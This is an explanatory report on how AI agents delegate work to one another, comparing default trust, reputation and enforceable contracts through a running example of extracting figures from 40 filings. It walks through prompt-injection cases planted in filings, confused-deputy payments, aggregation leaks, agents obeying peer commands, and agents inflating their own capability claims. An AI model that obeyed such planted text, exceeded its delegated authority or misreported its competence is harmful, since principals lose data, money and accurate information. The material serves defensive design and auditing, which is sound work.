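# Contracts, Reputation and Default Trust in Delegation Between AI Agents

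## What one AI agent relies on when it delegates to another

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a function (such as reading a file or sending a payment) and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software around the model runs the function and returns the result as text, which the model uses to work out its next step. Much of this communication uses two open standards. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the standard that connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) as the one that lets agents on different systems find each other and work together.

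When one AI agent hands a task to another, the first is the delegator and the second is the delegate. Besides instructions, the delegate usually needs files, a budget and permission to act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) therefore counts the transfer of authority and responsibility as part of delegation. In handing these over, the delegator may trust the delegate by default, or it may rely on the delegate's record or on explicit terms that a machine can check.

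### The forty filings

Suppose a company's finance agent needs revenue figures from 40 filings and hires another firm's agent to extract them. The job may cost at most $20 and must finish by 18:00, and the hired agent may read only the folder that contains the filings.

The company risks four things:

- **Bad work.** The outside agent may read thousands as millions, or make up a figure for a filing it could not parse. Language models produce such inventions in fluent, confident prose, so a wrong figure looks like a right one.
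- **Overspending.** Ye and Tan recount a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill came to 47,000 dollars. The system had no budget limit, no stop condition and no live monitoring of cost.
- **Leaked data.** The outside agent can send what it reads to someone else.
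- **Misuse of access.** The outside agent can use its way into the company's systems for some other purpose, or pass it on.

The extent of the last two risks depends on the credential, the digital token that lets its holder use a service. A bearer credential works for anyone who holds it. If the finance agent passes on its own bearer token for the whole file store, the outside agent can read every folder, and so can anyone who copies the token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this. A credential can carry explicit limits, such as read-only access to one folder. Alternatively, an intermediary can keep the credential and make the requests itself, so no one can copy the credential from the agent.

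A digital signature shows who sent a message but not whether the message is true. The sender computes it from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for messages that carry evidence with them, gives the example of one agent asking another to refund 120 dollars on an order, and notes that "a lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." If the outside agent sends a signed note saying it has read all 40 filings, the finance agent can confirm who sent the note but not whether the outside agent read them.

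The filings can also cause trouble. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions that appear anywhere in that stream. In a prompt injection, somebody exploits this by planting text in an agent's input to redirect the agent to their own purpose. One of the 40 filings might contain an instruction to AI readers, in white type, to send the folder's contents to an outside address. An agent that follows it does harm that its operator didn't intend. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, conclude that any form of trust is vulnerable to such input if it assumes an agent will keep to its training or its rules.

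### Three bases of trust

The three bases differ in what they take as evidence.

With **implicit trust**, the delegator relies on another agent because of its position in the system: it belongs to the same company, appears in the directory or writes on an internal channel. The delegator checks none of the agent's claims, messages or authority. In the running case, the finance agent hires the outside agent because the company's directory lists it, and copies the 40 figures into the accounts without checking them. Implicit trust needs no setup and is often in place before anyone has decided whether to use it. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a study of coding agents, finds that the terms of delegation in most current practice are implicit, pieced together from a prompt, folder permissions, the behaviour of the sandbox (the closed environment where the agent runs) and people's reviewing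 habits.

Position is weak evidence when someone can fake it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems in which an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among subagents, could draw on four subagents. One had a risky goal and the other three served the user. Swapping the subagents' model-family labels without changing the underlying models nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. When another subagent's evidence contradicted that response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average, ranging from 48.0% to 100% across systems. These percentages cover only runs in which such a contradiction arose, so they measure how often the orchestrator kept deferring to the risky subagent despite contrary evidence, not how often harm occurred. This deference was most common in the systems that ended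 with the least harm.

**Reputation-based trust** relies on evidence of past behaviour, such as ratings, completed transactions and the delegator's own earlier dealings with the agent. The finance agent might choose the outside agent because it has finished several hundred extraction jobs and clients rated them well. That record makes good work tonight more likely, but it doesn't prevent the agent from behaving differently this time, and a reputable agent can still be misled by a poisoned filing.

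A delegator must also be able to use the record it has. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that language models make poor use of their past dealings with a partner and rely on superficial cues in the current text. They also defer to other agents' opinions, even when these contradict information the model already has. The paper proposes a reasoning procedure that makes the model estimate how reliable each source is before it combines their answers. Without such a procedure, a finance agent may ignore the ratings even when they are in its input.

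In **contract-based trust**, the delegator relies on enforceable terms that limit what the delegate can do, whatever it intends. In the running case, the payment service refuses to go above 20 dollars, the credential expires at 18:00 and the file server rejects requests for any other folder. The finance agent writes these limits, the goal of the task and the consequences of failure into a delegation contract that software can read.

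According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), such a contract must specify the actions an agent may take, the conditions under which it may take them, and how those actions affect resources. The form comes from design by contract, a method in which programmers state what must be true before a piece of code runs (preconditions), what will be true afterwards (postconditions) and what the code leaves unchanged (invariants). For the filings, the precondition is a folder with 40 readable documents, the postcondition is one revenue figure for each, and the invariant is that the documents stay as they were. This is harder with agents than with ordinary code, because the effect of an action can depend on things the agent cannot fully see.

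*Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls the opposite arrangement "full delegation", in which the agent acts for its principal without constraints. Most contracts fall in between, since a term protects the delegator only if something enforces it. The term "the figures must be correct" gives no protection until a person or a program compares the figures with the filings. The limit to one folder keeps the outside agent out of the payroll, but it doesn't stop the agent from repeating what it read in the folder unless the agent runs somewhere that blocks outgoing traffic.

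Some classifications are finer. Hu and Rong, for example, list six trust models and separate third-party credentials from an agent's own claims and from money it puts at stake.

### Choosing a delegate and limiting it

Hu and Rong define trust as a belief that the other party has both the competence and the willingness to do the task. An agent can have one without the other. An honest agent that reads tables poorly returns wrong figures, while a skilled agent whose operator sells data returns perfect figures but keeps a copy of the folder. A test extraction on five filings with known answers would catch the first agent but not the second. Prompt injection makes the distinction less clear, because it can make a competent agent with a well-meaning operator behave like a hostile one for a few minutes.

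A delegator can respond to this uncertainty by choosing more carefully or by limiting the harm a bad choice can do. *Trust in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ramchurn et al., 2004) draws this distinction. In its terms, individual-level trust consists of an agent's beliefs about its partner's honesty, while system-level trust comes from rules of interaction that force participants to behave reliably. Reputation mainly helps with the choice, and contracts mainly limit the harm. Hu and Rong call technical constraint a substitute for trust, but the delegator still relies on the software that enforces the limits.

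*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how limiting what an agent can do can keep the outcome safe even when the agent's judgement is bad. In its experiment, language models received requests for protected actions that came with invalid proofs of authorisation. Two of the models, Nemotron and Llama, requested the action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively. A fixed program between the models and the tools checked each proof and blocked all of these requests. In a separate check with a single model, a false claim could pass the program when it came with a valid proof from a compromised signer, because the program tested whether the proof met the policy and had no access to the facts behind the claim.

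Each approach therefore covers risks that the other leaves open. A contract limits the loss if the finance agent has chosen badly to 20 dollars, an afternoon, and the contents of one folder. A record helps most with what the terms don't cover, which here is the accuracy of figures that nobody will recheck and the discretion of an agent that has already read the documents. Combining the two matters most in first dealings, when there is little record to go on. *Trust decision-making in multi-agent systems* proposes a model for that situation in which a delegator adds controls, such as explicit incentives and monitoring, to whatever trust it has in the available partners. It also counts reputation as a control, presumably because an agent that could lose its good reputation has a reason to behave well.

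Relying on trust alone is risky. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes an earlier finding, under the name "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox", that as agents trust each other more, they complete more tasks but also expose more information and let authority expand beyond its original scope. The paper proposes making an agent's permissions depend on a measure of trust that the system keeps updating and can withdraw.

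### Where the ideas come from

The word "contract" first had a weaker meaning in this field. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for networked computers to divide up a problem that none of them could solve alone. A computer with a task to delegate acts as manager and broadcasts an announcement with four parts: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline for bids. Idle computers rank the announcements and bid on one that suits them. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract to a contractor, which does the work and reports back. The contractor may also split the task and act as manager for the parts. In Smith's example, a processor that needs sensor data asks for bidders in a given area. One node replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and the award specifies which two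 to use.

The manager takes a bidder's list of sensors at face value. The protocol has no step for checking whether the bidder owns them, and no penalty if it does not. Smith describes the arrangement as cooperative, and if a contractor breaks down, the manager notices and announces the task again. If the finance agent used this protocol for the filings, it would find an agent that offers to do the job by 18:00 and rely on that offer by default. Ye and Tan describe the later change of meaning as a shift from asking "who should do this task?" to asking within what bounds an agent may perform it.

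Treating trust as a quantity goes back to Marsh (1994). *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* gives one agent's trust in another a value from −1, meaning complete distrust, up to but not including +1. It excludes +1 because that would mean blind trust, and an agent that trusts blindly has stopped considering the other party. By that definition, much of what is called implicit trust between agents today would not count as trust.

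For a particular job $\alpha$, agent $x$ computes its situational trust in agent $y$ as

$$T_x(y,\alpha) = U_x(\alpha) \times I_x(\alpha) \times \widehat{T_x(y)}$$

where $U$ is the utility of the job to $x$, $I$ its importance, and $\widehat{T_x(y)}$ an estimate of $x$'s general trust in $y$, drawn from similar situations in the past. Agent $x$ cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold:

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{perceived risk}}{\text{perceived competence} + \widehat{T_x(y)}} \times I_x(\alpha)$$

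The formula separates competence from general trust, which Marsh describes as the expectation that the other agent will act in one's interest and not try to do harm.

For example, suppose the finance agent has dealt with the outside agent three times, with resulting trust values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. It puts the utility of the job at 0.8, its importance at 0.6, the risk at 0.4 and the other agent's competence at 0.8. An agent that Marsh calls a realist averages its past trust values, which gives 0.7 here. Its situational trust is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34. That is above the threshold of 0.16, so it hires the outside agent. A pessimist uses the lowest past value, 0.4, which lowers its situational trust to 0.19 and raises its threshold to 0.20, so it declines. If the folder also held unpublished results and the risk rose to 0.9, the realist would decline too, because its threshold would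 rise to 0.36.

Marsh acknowledged weak points in his model. Multiplying a negative utility by a negative trust gives a positive number, so an agent can appear to trust a partner it distrusts when it expects to lose from the job. If distrust outweighs competence, the denominator of the threshold turns negative, and more risk then makes cooperation easier. He thought later work might remove trust from the threshold formula again. Importance multiplies both the trust value and the threshold, so it drops out of the comparison whenever it is above zero. The inputs are also subjective estimates, so the result can be no better than the finance agent's guess at the risk.

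## Finding what a system already trusts by default

Most implicit trust in an agent system comes from defaults. A developer connects two agents, the software's standard settings determine what each may do, and nobody revisits those settings as long as the work gets done. An audit identifies them so that the company can decide which to keep.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose a strict standard for judging an agent's limits. They assume that an attacker fully controls what the agent's language model writes, and they call a system well governed only if the agent still cannot exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it. A limit that fails under this assumption depends on the model behaving well. The standard therefore shows which limits software enforces and which exist only as instructions. It doesn't predict how often something will go wrong, because most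 models behave well most of the time.

An auditor can apply the standard to the credentials that agents pass on, the messages they act on, and the decisions about what they may do. Credentials come first because they limit what a delegate can do, whatever anyone tells it.

### Credentials passed on unchanged

For each delegation, the auditor compares the delegator's credential with the one the delegate receives. If they are identical, the delegate has all of the delegator's access. If they differ, the auditor checks what the new credential gives access to, whether it allows changes or only reading, when it expires, and whether it works from any machine. Shared credentials can be in configuration files that several agents read, or in settings that a sub-agent inherits from the agent that started it.

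The auditor can test for default trust directly by using the delegate's credential to request something the task doesn't need, such as a payroll file in the running case. If the file server returns it, the company is relying on the outside agent not to look.

Suppose the finance agent passes its own bearer token for the whole file store to the outside agent. The outside agent splits the 40 filings among four sub-agents and gives each one the token. One sub-agent includes it in a request to an online service that reads scanned tables and keeps a log of requests. The outside agent returns the correct figures by 18:00, and the finance agent pays the 20 dollars. The token still works the next morning, when somebody with access to the log uses it to download the payroll. The company's records attribute the download to the finance agent because the token belongs to it. No model made a mistake and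 nobody ignored an instruction, but a token that opened only one folder and expired at 18:00 would have prevented the download.

### Messages obeyed as instructions

An agent's input mixes text from its principal with text from other agents, tools, documents and its own stored notes. The auditor lists these sources and works out what a message from each could cause the agent to do. A reply limited to 40 numbers in a fixed format can do little harm beyond being wrong. Free text sent to a model that can also use credentials is more dangerous, because it can change what the agent tries to do. Stored notes belong on the list because they can affect the agent long after they are saved. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session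 weeks later.

In the running case, suppose filing 23 contains planted text claiming that its revenue figure is provisional and that the company's board papers hold the final one. The outside agent reads this and reports that it needs the board papers to finish. The finance agent's goal is a complete set of figures, so it treats the request as the next step and opens the second folder. The finance agent never read the filing, so the planted text influenced it only through a reasonable request from the agent the company had hired.

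Experiments from 2025 suggested that models were especially easy to lead in this way. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) found that models which had resisted harmful commands given directly carried out the same commands when a peer agent asked. Figures differ between versions of the paper; in the version that covers 17 models, 82.4% of them complied with a peer agent's commands.

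Those were models of the GPT-4o and Claude 4 generation, and later results were less uniform. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) tested 2026 models. One model obeyed a text in every trial when its instructions presented the text as its own assignment, and refused the same text in every trial when they presented it as a peer's message. Newer models resisted better, though not uniformly. The wording that introduces a channel in an agent's standing instructions therefore affects how much the agent trusts that channel, and the auditor should read it with that in mind. It is a weak control because its effect varies from model to model.

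Proving who sent a message doesn't solve the problem either. Mao and colleagues tested a defence that kept subagents' identity labels and proved them genuine. They ran it with one orchestrating model, Minimax-M3, under three harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). Their score for harm at the end of the task rose under all three, by 6.5 points in one and only 0.2 in another. They explain that the proof makes a risky subagent's label more credible. Hiding the labels worked better and improved 20 of 24 comparisons, although the harm score still rose slightly under two harnesses.

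Some requests look harmless individually but are harmful in combination. In an experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), an adversary had several students' agents each ask a professor's agent about a single weekday, then combined the answers into a weekly calendar. In every run, the professor's agent disclosed the professor's availability and named the events on the calendar. Some attempts to reconstruct the week failed, but only because agents made errors in relaying or recording the answers. An auditor therefore has to consider what another party could learn from all its requests together. The outside agent might ask why the company wants each figure, one filing at a time, and end up with a good idea of which firm the company plans to buy.

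### Permission decisions left to the model

For each limit on the job, the auditor looks for the code that enforces it. A limit that appears only in the prompt holds only if the model follows it. To check whether a limit is enforced, the auditor can replace the model in a test copy of the system with a short script that requests the forbidden action, and see whether anything blocks it. A script is better than a live model because a well-behaved model may never request the action, which would leave a missing check undetected.

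Suppose the finance agent's prompt says never to pay more than 20 dollars for the extraction. The outside agent returns the figures with an invoice for 200 dollars, explaining that twelve filings contained scanned tables and that its operator has changed banks. The finance agent's model weighs this explanation against the rule, concludes that the extra work justifies the price, and writes a payment request. The payment software checks that the amount is a number and that the account number has the right form, then sends 200 dollars to the new account.

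*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an agent has. Per-call authorisation determines whether the agent may make a particular call, with those values, in that context. The finance agent in the example has only the first control, so its access to the payment tool lets it pay anyone any amount.

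In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from a 1988 article by Hardy, whose example SC Media retells. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a directory of billing files. A user told it to put its output where a billing file was, and it overwrote the file. The compiler worked as intended but had no way to tell whose authority it was using. In the running case, the finance agent is the deputy, because the outside agent cannot take money from the company's account and gets the finance agent to send it. Checking identities wouldn't have helped, because both agents were who they claimed to be.

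Language models make this old problem harder to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. Training a model to favour real instructions can help, but the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's advice to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

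Some permission rules were applied by people and never written into software. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) describes a confused-deputy case at Meta in which a support assistant carried out a valid series of permitted operations for whoever was talking to it. The article argues that a human support worker would have refused a stranger's request to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. An auditor should therefore ask what the people who used to do the job checked without a written rule. For example, a bookkeeper might have phoned before paying into a new account, a step that left no trace in the payment software.

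The protection that a model's own judgement gives depends on the model. Mellafe Zuvic reports a companion test of 27 models with planted instructions that presented an unauthorised action as necessary for the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The attempts were made in a sandbox, on one author's test set, and he gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. Even so, a company that lets the model decide what is permitted should repeat the audit when it moves the agent to a cheaper model.

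### What four frameworks provide by default

Developers usually build an agent system on a framework, a library of ready-made code for connecting models, tools and other agents, and the system inherits the framework's defaults. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which they count as a fourth.

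They consider four threats. The first is the confused deputy. The second is token theft, in which someone copies a credential and uses it elsewhere. The third is privilege escalation, in which planted text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't require. The fourth is that an attacker may take over a sub-agent that has more authority than its part of the work needs. They derive eight requirements from these threats, which the table applies to the filings. The last column gives their ratings for MCP.

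| Requirement | In the running case | Threats it addresses | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable authority | Every token leads back to the employee who approved the job | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent | Partial |
| Narrowing at each hand-over | The outside agent can give its sub-agents less access than it has, never more | Confused deputy, escalation, compromised sub-agent | Absent |
| Credentials tied to their holder | A copied token fails when another program presents it | Token theft | Partial |
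| Short lifetime | The token expires at 18:00 | Token theft, escalation | Present |
| Automatic replacement of keys | A stolen secret key soon stops working | Token theft | Partial or absent |
| Prompt revocation | If the company cancels at 16:00, the file server soon refuses requests | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent | Partial or absent |
| Tamper-evident log | Each file access shows the chain of agents behind it | All, by detection | Absent or partial |
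| Enforcement outside the model | Separate software decides each request | All | Partial |

Three of the MCP entries carry two ratings because Dantuluri and Sundi's own tables disagree about them.

The ratings are based on three kinds of evidence. Dantuluri and Sundi ran the attacks on LangGraph 1.2.10, using a script in place of the model so that the result depended only on the framework. They inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, and they read MCP's authorisation specification of 28 July 2026.

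By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements and stopped none of the four threats. If an attacker controls the model, its out-of-scope tool calls go through unless the developer has added a check. MCP did somewhat better. Its specification ties each token to one server, so a thief cannot use a stolen token on another server. Dantuluri and Sundi count this as partial protection against token theft. MCP leaves the other three threats open and has no way to narrow authority as one agent hands work to the next.

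LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen aren't presented as authorisation systems, so their results reflect a missing layer rather than a defect in the code. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine existing standards with their list and found that none covers the whole list. Some standards record who delegated what to whom and others tie a token to its holder, but no standard profile combines these functions for agents that delegate to agents. Deployments can also fall short of the specifications. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication.

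The paper also includes a baseline system that failed against all four threats. That result is weak evidence by itself because the baseline's design made failure almost certain. Dantuluri and Sundi built it to represent common practice, with one broad bearer credential for every agent and all permission decisions left to the model.

### The broker and the reach experiment

To close the gap, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. Applied to the filings, it would work as follows:

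1. An employee signs in, and the broker issues the finance agent a token that records what the employee allowed.
2. The finance agent asks the broker to exchange this for a narrower token for the outside agent. The new token permits reading one folder until 18:00, and only a program that can prove it is the outside agent may use it. The broker alone holds the secret key that signs tokens, so no agent can forge one or widen its limits.
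3. Each request for a file passes through the broker, which checks the signature, whether anyone has revoked the token, who is presenting it, and whether the request falls within its limits. No language model takes part in the decision.
4. The broker adds the chain of delegation to a tamper-evident log. If the company revokes the finance agent's token, the outside agent's token stops working as well.

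The broker blocked all four threats in the tests. It also withstood eleven attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. However, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also impersonate the program it belonged to. The scheme therefore depends on identifying programs reliably, which may be harder when the delegate runs on another firm's machines.

The paper's best-known figures come from an experiment on reach, the number of actions a sub-agent can perform after an attacker takes it over. The experiment covered 2,000 randomly generated delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource. With a shared bearer credential, the sub-agent could always perform all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could perform exactly the actions its sub-task required, 1.5 on average.

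The environment was synthetic, and a larger one would have produced a more striking ratio, because a credential that opens everything gives access to however many actions the experimenters create. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and put more weight on the fact that, under the broker, what an agent can reach depends on its task and doesn't grow with the system. A company with ten times as many folders would expose ten times as much through a shared token, but no more through a narrow one.

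An outside agent with narrow authority can still misuse it, for example by inventing a figure or leaking the filings it may read. Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker blocks the confused deputy, but this can only mean that it blocks misuse beyond the delegated task. A planted instruction that stays within the task would still get through.

Caution is also warranted because both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, LLM Shield. They also haven't released the broker's code, connected the broker to any of the frameworks they examined, or tested the whole arrangement with a live model. The broker added a measured 2.6 microseconds per decision, which is tiny compared with a model's response time, but they note that the main burden is running the broker and the identity system it needs.

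Dantuluri and Sundi cite Mellafe Zuvic's work as independent support. He examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe to see whether they check the values in a tool call by default before running it. All three limited which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values. He also gave LangChain a fixed model output with an instruction to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the standard code made the change in a simulated payment system.

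The two studies overlap only on LangChain and LangGraph, so their agreement doesn't extend to CrewAI, AutoGen or MCP. Mellafe Zuvic looked at a single agent calling its tools and did not examine hand-overs between agents. He also proposes his own control, but acknowledges its limits, writing that "containment is not cure." The two studies were done separately and with different methods, and they support each other on the narrow point that LangGraph's defaults leave authorisation to the developer. Anyone with the source code can check this.

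### When default trust is reasonable

Default trust needs no setup, but checking takes time. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, forcing a check before each change to the workspace raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds under one harness and from 132 to 187 seconds under another. Under a third harness, the check worsened six of eight vulnerability measures because too few of the subagents' answers reached the orchestrator for it to compare.

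Too much checking can also cancel the benefit of delegating. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports a game in which six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could pay to verify a teammate's work. The agent that formed trust fastest and committed to its decisions won every scenario with adversity, and the agent that never formed trust lost every one. A penalty for indecision, not misplaced trust, caused 99% of that second agent's deaths in the game. The order of the agents between these two changed with the scenario. The result shows that refusing to trust can be harmful, but it doesn't justify trusting strangers, because the rules penalized hesitation heavily and the agents could learn from a teammate's record.

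Default trust makes most sense when one organisation runs all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), gives an internal claims-processing pipeline as an example. The company running it can change or stop any of the agents without asking anyone. That control reduces the need for terms between the agents, but it doesn't make them reliable.

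The stakes should also be low and the work easy to undo. An in-house agent that sorts copies of the company's own invoices into draft folders meets these conditions if a clerk reviews the folders, because the clerk can refile a misplaced invoice in a minute. The auditor should test whether the work really is easy to undo. In Mao and colleagues' tests, once an orchestrator had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. A deleted file is recoverable only if someone kept a copy, and no one can recall a document that has left the company.

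An arrangement that began under these conditions no longer meets them once the company brings in an outside agent, because the case depends on one company owning every agent. The company cannot read the outside agent's instructions, choose its model or shut it down. Reid and colleagues conclude that governance that is enough within one organisation does not carry over to dealings between several.

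Untrusted input has a similar effect even when every agent is in-house. If the invoice-sorting agent starts reading documents from other companies, strangers can feed text to its model, which also exposes any agent that acts on its messages. The 40 filings are untrusted input too, regardless of who extracts the figures.

New tools can make an agent's mistakes more harmful, even if the same people run the agent and it reads the same material. An agent that can only fill in a draft sheet will, at worst, produce a bad draft. If a developer later gives it access to payments or email, the same mistake can move money or disclose a file, while the prompt and credentials may still date from before it had that access. The company should therefore repeat the audit before it switches on a new tool, starting with the credential that the tool will use.

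## Choosing a delegate by its claims and its record

Suppose the finance agent searches a public registry for help with the 40 filings and finds several outside agents that offer to extract figures. The company runs none of them, so the finance agent has no good reason to trust any by default. It needs evidence, which can range from an agent's own description to results on tests that somebody else designed and ran.

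### Evidence about a stranger

An agent's description of itself is the weakest evidence for choosing it as a delegate. In the A2A protocol, an agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file that lists its skills. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that this list states only whether the agent has a skill. The card has no field for how often the agent gets a task right, which inputs it handles badly, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim should be rechecked. A careful agent and a careless one can therefore publish identical cards. The careless agent's card may even be an honest mistake, because language models judge their own competence poorly.

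Cards are still useful for finding candidates. Hu and Rong note that no outside authority can keep certifying facts that change constantly, such as whether an agent has spare capacity. They recommend using cards to shortlist agents and stronger evidence to choose among them.

A delegator's own experience with an agent is harder to inflate, but there is usually little of it. The delegator can get more by sending tasks whose answers it already knows, which Mittal calls challenges. It may need many of them, because an agent that reads 80% of filings correctly has a 33% chance of getting five out of five right, but only about a 1% chance of getting twenty out of twenty. Adding 20 test filings to a job of 40 increases the work by half. The test also fails if the agent can tell which filings are tests and takes more care with them.

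Other clients' ratings provide more evidence, but the delegator then depends on the raters' honesty and on what they chose to rate. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. A language model rated the quality of about three comments from each agent. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.02) with the agents' karma, the platform's own score. Median karma was 117 for agents with poor comments and 116 for agents with good ones. A second model's ratings of 3,306 comments agreed closely with the first's. The study covers comments, not delegated work, but it gives delegators reason to be cautious about treating popularity as evidence of competence.

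In third-party attestation, an independent evaluator tests the agent and signs a statement of the result. Hu and Rong value this for first contacts, because a model cannot produce someone else's valid signature just by writing persuasively. But the evaluator may be careless or corrupt, the agent's behaviour may change after the test, and a client may rely on the statement for a kind of work that the evaluator never tested. Mittal proposes that evaluators work like notaries, publishing the benchmark, the random seed and a signed transcript so that anyone could repeat the test. Repeating it would expose invented results but not a biased choice of tests.

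Benchmarks make agents comparable by testing them on the same tasks. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, proposes labelling every quality score with its origin: claimed by the agent, observed in use, attested by an issuer or measured by an external benchmark. A benchmarked 0.85 should then outweigh a self-claimed 0.95 for the same skill. The ranking of these origins from weak to strong is only a rough guide. If an agent correctly extracted twenty of the company's own filings last week, that is better evidence for this job than last year's benchmark score on shop receipts.

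### When choosing by claims is worse than chance

Prakash's experiments, published in March 2026, test what happens when a delegator accepts delegates' claims about their quality without checking them. He simulated ten delegates with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02, and three inflated it by 0.35 to 0.45, which made their claims the highest. A router, the program that assigns tasks, distributed 100 tasks under each of three rules. Prakash also ran a smaller version with real Claude models on ten reasoning tasks.

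| Basis for choosing | Simulated quality (0 to 1) | Real models, judged score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Random choice | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Attested quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

In the first result, which Prakash calls the provenance paradox, having information about quality led to worse choices than having none. This happens because a router that always picks the highest claim will always pick an inflater when inflaters make the highest claims, however many good delegates there are. A random choice sometimes picks an honest one.

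The 0.95 warrants more caution because the router in the "attested" condition used each delegate's true quality, which the simulation already knew. It therefore measures the value of perfect information, not of a real attestation service, which Prakash acknowledges he has not built. He also reports an effect size (the gap between two means, measured in units of their spread) of 9.51 for attested over random choice, but the means and standard deviations in his own results give about 2.2, so the means are safer to use.

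The paradox also depends on the mix of delegates. Prakash varied the share of inflaters, the size of the inflation and the number of delegates across 36 configurations. Choosing by claims did worse than chance in only 10 of them, mostly where at least 30% of delegates inflated their scores by a medium or large amount. Where inflation was slight or inflaters were few, choosing by claims could beat choosing at random, though it never did as well as choosing by true quality.

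The test with real models provides weak support. The candidates were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku limited to answers of one or two sentences. The restricted Haiku claimed the highest quality, so choosing by claims sent it every task. It scored 0.4 points below random choice, but the test had only ten tasks and no reported spread. Choosing by attestation sent every task to Sonnet and did no better than random choice. The tasks may have been too easy to separate the models, since even the restricted Haiku averaged 8.90. Sonnet was the judge, so it graded its own answers.

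Mittal argues that false claims lower the quality of a market over time. He applies the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones pay an average price for both. If clients cannot tell careful extractors from careless ones, the careful operator pays for better models and checks but earns no more. Operators then stop investing in quality, and the average falls. According to Mittal, honest claims become the better strategy once a false claim costs a poor agent more to maintain than it brings in. Challenges, attestation and reputation can all raise that cost. He offers a formal argument and an illustrative simulation with invented reliability figures, but no measurements from a live market.

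### The Beta score

To use a record, the delegator must turn past outcomes into an estimate of future ones. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, do this by counting. For an agent with $r$ good outcomes and $s$ bad ones, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The score is the share of an agent's jobs that went well, after adding one good and one bad outcome to its record. An agent with 8 good jobs and 2 bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75, and a newcomer scores 1/2. The score is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the outcomes so far. Before any job, every rate from 0 to 1 counts as equally plausible. The two added outcomes keep a single success from producing a perfect score, so an agent with one good job and no bad ones scores 0.67. A job that went partly well can add a fraction to both the good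 and bad counts.

The score alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with 80 good jobs and 20 bad ones scores 0.79, only slightly above the agent with 8 and 2, but the standard deviation of its curve is 0.04 instead of 0.12. The difference in standard deviation is greatest at 0.5, the score of both a newcomer and an agent with 50 successes and 50 failures. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore treats a reputation's level and its maturity, meaning the amount of evidence behind it, as separate quantities.

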